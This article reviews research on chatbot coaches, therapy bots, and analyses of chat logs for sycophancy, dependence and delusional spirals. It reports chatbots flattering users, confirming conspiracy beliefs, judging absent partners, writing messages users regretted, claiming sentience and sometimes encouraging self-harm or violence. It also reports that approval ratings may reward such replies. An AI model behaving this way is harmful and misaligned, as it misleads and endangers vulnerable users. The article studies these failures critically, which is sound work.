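Bloom, an exercise app from Stanford University, includes a chatbot coach called Beebo. Beebo uses motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for change instead of telling them what to do. Before each reply, one language model chooses a strategy, such as asking an open question, and another writes the message. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to spend four weeks using either the full app or a version without a language model. Both versions had goals, weekly plans, reminders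 and a picture of a garden that grew as people completed their plans.

| Change over the study | With Beebo (26 people) | Without Beebo (28 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one's current activity is good for one's health, out of 5 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with one's activity, out of 5 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Belief that exercise is enjoyable, out of 5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in one's ability to exercise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
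| Share who got at least 150 minutes of exercise a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |

The first four rows come from questionnaires. The researchers did not run significance tests on them because they had collected many measures without firm predictions, so the differences in mindset may be due to chance. Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset* nevertheless presents the change in mindset as the main result, which the questionnaires cannot establish. In interviews, people with Beebo also described more varied changes, including less guilt about missed workouts.

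Activity data from the participants' watches showed that, across both groups, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much their activity rose, and the small differences favoured the version without Beebo. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. It also can't show how much the app contributed, because everyone had some version of it. Participants had volunteered, were paid, and took part in May and June, when better weather may have made exercise more appealing.

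It is unclear whether Beebo's users had learned something true. One realised that digging holes in the garden counted as exercise, which is accurate and useful. But since both groups were about equally active, the Beebo users' extra satisfaction doesn't seem to have come from doing more. Some of it may have come from Beebo's constant encouragement. One user complained that Beebo seemed to be talking them out of the work by suggesting they do less. Judging their own efforts more kindly might keep people exercising for years or make them content with too little, and four weeks is too short to tell.

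The comparison also provides little evidence on whether asking works better than prescribing, because the other group had no chatbot. Testing this would require a second chatbot coach that gave people a plan and told them to follow it.

### Solution-focused chatbots

Solution-focused therapy depends less on people explaining themselves correctly. Therapists spend little time on the causes of a problem and instead ask what would be better and what small step might help. A solution-focused chatbot might ask the wedding guest what they would like the friendship to look like in a month, and what they could do about it this week. The guest could answer without knowing whether they are afraid of failing in public.

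Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested a solution-focused chatbot with 147 adults who weren't receiving psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 of them had access to it, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

Compared with the last group, both chatbot groups improved by a little under half a standard deviation on one depression scale, but neither improved significantly on a second one or on measures of anxiety and well-being. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any outcome, so the trial provides no evidence that the solution-focused method added anything. People knew which group they were in, and those who expected a chatbot to help may have rated their symptoms more favourably. Only 39% of the solution-focused group completed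 all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

How credible people find a source may also be a poor guide to how much it helps them. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* reports a trial of online cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Before the trial began, 74% of 349 people thought the treatment would be more credible with feedback from a human therapist, and 14% thought it would be more credible with feedback from AI. After treatment, symptoms were similar in people who had received human feedback and those who had received AI feedback, but the comparison included only about 93 people and could have missed a modest difference.

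## What real conversations show about dependence and regret

The people in these trials knew researchers were studying them. Chat logs cover people who turn to a chatbot of their own accord, sometimes for months, and who occasionally come back to say how its advice worked out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

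### What the researchers rated

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- distorted beliefs, where the chatbot confirms something false or states as fact something it can't know
- value judgements, where the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or what matters
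- actions, where the user lets the chatbot make a personal decision or write a personal message.

The wedding guest could score on all three. Claude might tell them the friend is definitely punishing them, which it can't know. They might ask Claude whether they are a bad person and accept its answer. They might have Claude write the apology and send it unchanged.

These scales measure the potential for harm, so a conversation can score highly because the user keeps asking for moral verdicts, even if every verdict is sound. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a doctor, whose influence over patients could do harm even if the doctor's advice is excellent. To find actual harm, they looked for signs of it in the same conversation, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

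### How a model did the rating

To protect users' privacy, nobody read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as requests for coding help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations and described what happened in them. The researchers used software to group similar descriptions and summarise each group.

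To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations that users had shared as feedback, using these three scales and four others. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would do so for every rating except "severe".

Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often Opus wrongly gives a severe rating. Opus rated roughly 1,100 conversations severe for distorted beliefs, about 1% of those it rated. If it wrongly gave that rating to just 1 in 200 conversations, about half of the severe cases would be errors. In a separate check, the first filter also wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

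Like Claude in the original conversation, Opus had only the user's account. The rating instructions give an example of severe distortion in which the chatbot, without verifying anything, agrees that a user's husband is a narcissist and may be poisoning them, and urges the user to leave. That conversation would get the same rating even if the husband really was dangerous.

### How common these conversations were

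Anthropic's summary of the research gives approximate rates for each level:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements left to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions left to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerable user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

Milder cases were more common for actions than for the other two categories. Severe cases were rarest for actions, probably because a severe rating required someone to hand over many decisions in different areas of life, and few single conversations cover that much.

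The researchers expected four things to make harm more likely: vulnerability, such as being in a crisis; attachment to the chatbot; dependence on it; and treating it as an authority. Harm and the potential for harm were both more common when these were present. However, the same model made all the ratings from the same transcripts, and a phrase such as "tell me what to do" could count towards more than one rating, so some of the correlation may come from the rating method.

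Rates varied widely by subject. The paper reports that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three main scales, while Anthropic's chart shows closer to 9.5%. The rate was 5% to 6% for health and for society and culture. Software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, had a rate close to zero. The overall averages therefore greatly understate how often these patterns appear when people ask about their own lives.

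### Persecution stories, verdicts and scripts

In one group of severe cases, users described technical glitches, coincidences or other people's social media posts, and Claude treated these as proof of a conspiracy, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations typically ran to 30 exchanges or more. Users asked "am I crazy?", took each reply as further proof and added relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies to the plot.

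Claude rarely distorted beliefs by inventing facts. It more often validated what the user already thought, or gave precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt.

Users who asked for value judgements often wanted Claude to judge someone who wasn't there. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users to leave or block them, and in some conversations divided the blame by percentage. Users repeatedly asked "am I wrong?" and rarely objected to the answer. Most of the conversations about distorted beliefs escalated, but conversations about value judgements usually stayed at the same level, with users returning to ask about the same dispute.

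In conversations about actions, Claude often wrote complete messages for users to send. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic texts over 50 to 100 exchanges, including emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users replied "perfect" or "I'll send this" and came back for the next message.

Some people depended on Claude for much smaller decisions, such as "should I shower or eat first". In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe dependence, people had lost or rejected all other support, though most people had some other support.

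Another group of users repeatedly asked for reassurance about their health or a relationship. Claude often told them that they were seeking reassurance compulsively, and many agreed but then asked again. Accepting this accurate description of their behaviour didn't change it, at least within the conversation.

### Who regretted it

Opus flagged signs that people had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), and signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check these ratings against.

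In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some recipients blocked or rejected the users, and some arguments got worse.

We can't reliably estimate how many people regretted what they did by comparing the 270 conversations with the roughly 13,000 that had a moderate or severe rating for actions, which would give a figure of 2%. People whose message went badly may never have told Claude, and those whose message went well had little reason to report back. Regret was also one of the main signs the researchers used to identify harm, so it is unsurprising that the people they identified were unhappy.

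Regret also doesn't prove that the message caused the damage. The relationship may already have been ending, and a user who tells the chatbot "you made me do stupid things" after sending a cruel text may be shifting the blame. Still, people who complained that the words didn't sound like them had identified a problem with the message itself, whatever the recipient thought of it.

In another group of about 50 conversations, people acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and some lost money or became isolated. Most still held those beliefs. Regret is therefore a poor way to find the people a chatbot has misled most, because they would first have to discover that they were wrong.

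### Approval and what it means for training

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares it with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. On all three scales, conversations rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average, and the pattern held across subjects.

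Approval fell well below average when people showed signs of regretting an action, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Approval was also low for harmful value judgements, but that result deserves little weight because the researchers found no confirmed example of such harm when they checked the ratings.

This doesn't establish that users prefer replies with more potential for harm. Someone who has sent 50 messages is probably enjoying the conversation, and nobody saw an alternative reply from Claude. But experiments that randomly assigned people to an agreeing or disapproving chatbot also found that they preferred agreement, which makes a preference for potentially harmful replies more plausible.

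Training a chatbot to earn thumbs up might therefore encourage the behaviour that these ratings flag. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers created 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or confirm a dubious belief, and generated 32 replies to each. They then had the preference model choose the best reply from larger and larger samples. If it favoured replies that took over the user's judgement, it should have chosen them more often as the samples grew, but how often it chose them changed little.

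So this preference model probably wouldn't have made the problem much worse, but it wouldn't have fixed it either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained a chatbot on these classifications might end up with one that gives the same advice with more disclaimers.

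### Whether the problem is growing

In the feedback data, moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. But the increase continued over several months, so the new models alone can't explain it.

A change in who gives feedback could produce the same pattern. Suppose users give feedback on 1,000 conversations in a month, and 50 of those conversations have a moderate or severe rating. If better models lead to 400 fewer complaints about failed tasks, the same 50 conversations make up 8.3% of the total instead of 5%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

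Sharma and colleagues can't tell which of these explanations is right. They found that the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the increase. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, increasingly flattering models are an unlikely cause. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025, then fell towards the end of the year.

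### Requests for personal guidance

In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which used conversations from March and April 2026, a model judged 9% of the conversations sycophantic overall, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sharma and colleagues found a much lower figure for relationships, 8%, but theirs is the share of all conversations on the subject with at least a moderate potential for harm, while the 25% is the share of requests for guidance with any sycophancy.

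In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it found romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because users asked it to.

More frequent pushback from users explains very little of the higher rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, though Anthropic attributes part of the difference to it. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere. Conversations with pushback were 9 percentage points more likely to be sycophantic, so the additional pushback would raise the rate by only about half a point, and relationships were 16 points above the overall rate. It probably matters more that the AI gets only one side of an emotional dispute, whether or not the user objects to its first answer.

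Anthropic used a deliberately difficult test to measure how far it had reduced sycophancy in Opus 4.7. The new model had to continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as if their replies were its own. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and an earlier model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply is more useful than either reassurance or criticism, though the test can't show whether the user would have accepted it.

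### Logs from people who became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious cases. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. Many of these people came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions, so the sample can't show how common such cases are.

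The researchers defined 28 categories of behaviour and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply them to every message. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time on a sample of 560 messages. By this count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, and in 18 of the 19 logs they claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented themselves as sentient. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

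More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, or more than 80% according to another passage in the paper. This doesn't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the researchers had no ordinary conversations for comparison and they counted restating what the user had said as sycophancy. In the career trial by Nepal and colleagues, where nobody was reported to be delusional, the chatbot praised or reassured people in about half its messages.

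Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Affection may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express it. All 19 users expressed friendship or love for the chatbot. One stayed attached even after concluding that it might have lied. This user forgave the chatbot because it might not have known, and said that a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight.

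The chatbots often handled crises badly. Users mentioned suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged it or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases, though one passage in the paper gives 17%.

### Who leads whom

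A chatbot in these logs might have been repeating beliefs that the user would have developed anyway. People's delusions have long included radio and television, though those technologies didn't necessarily cause the delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* uses the same logs to test whether a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot predicts delusional messages from the other, after accounting for what each had already written.

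Users and chatbots seemed to influence each other. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, losing half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the larger effect. The chatbot's messages influenced its own later ones for even longer, losing half their effect in about 2.5 turns. On average, this effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion.

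On this account, the user tends to introduce or escalate an idea and the chatbot keeps it going. This resembles the feedback loop in simulations of Bayesian users, except that here the loop depends largely on the chatbot's consistency with itself. But the chatbot's replies could appear to predict the user's later messages without causing them. For example, if a user stopped sleeping and became manic, their messages might grow more delusional over several days whatever the chatbot wrote.

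### Telling a chatbot not to simply agree

If chatbots help sustain delusions, telling them not to agree automatically might help, as it did in simulations by De La Rosa and Madisetti at Georgia Tech in October 2026.

The effect may not last if the instruction comes too late. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tried several corrections partway through simulated conversations, including an instruction at the fourth turn to be honest. The models pushed back at first, but returned to affirming the delusion within a few turns once the simulated user carried on as before. The models correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them outside the conversation.

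Luthra suspects that the models were staying consistent with their own earlier replies. The experiment was small, ran mostly on one model and didn't test this explanation, but the real logs show a similar pattern. If the explanation is right, an instruction should work better if it is given before the chatbot has agreed to anything. The wedding guest might also get a more critical answer by starting a new conversation and asking what is wrong with the first chatbot's theory, without saying whose it is.

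Counting affirming replies can also hide replies that both validate and challenge a claim. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), raters read simulated conversations with two generations of ChatGPT. One rater noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged inaccurate claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. A user who wants confirmation could remember that statement and ignore the rest.

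*DelusionEval* (2026) points out that earlier tests of how chatbots respond to delusions weren't based on real users' conversations, so if a simulation shows a large drop in replies that affirm delusions, the drop may be smaller in practice.

### What the person would have done anyway

Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, which makes dependence particularly hard to measure. Someone who opens a new chat about a different worry every night for a month might appear as 30 unremarkable conversations. Someone else might write "I can't get through my day without you" once, after a bad week, and get a severe rating.

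Even a complete record of someone's chats wouldn't show what they would have done without those conversations. Some of the people who ended a relationship after Claude called their partner toxic may have come to the conversation looking for permission to leave.

People also differ in what they could use instead of a chatbot. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Others said they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. A mediocre answer might be the best help available to this second group, even if people in the first could get better advice from a friend.

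Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance. Interviews would show whether the guest sent the apology and how the friend responded, but the guest may not know whether they would have apologised anyway. A comparison group would help with this. A company with a new version that it expects to be less sycophantic could give that version to a random half of consenting users, then ask both halves a month later what they did and whether they regret it. This design would only delay an improvement for some participants, whereas deliberately exposing people to a chatbot that feeds delusions would be unethical.
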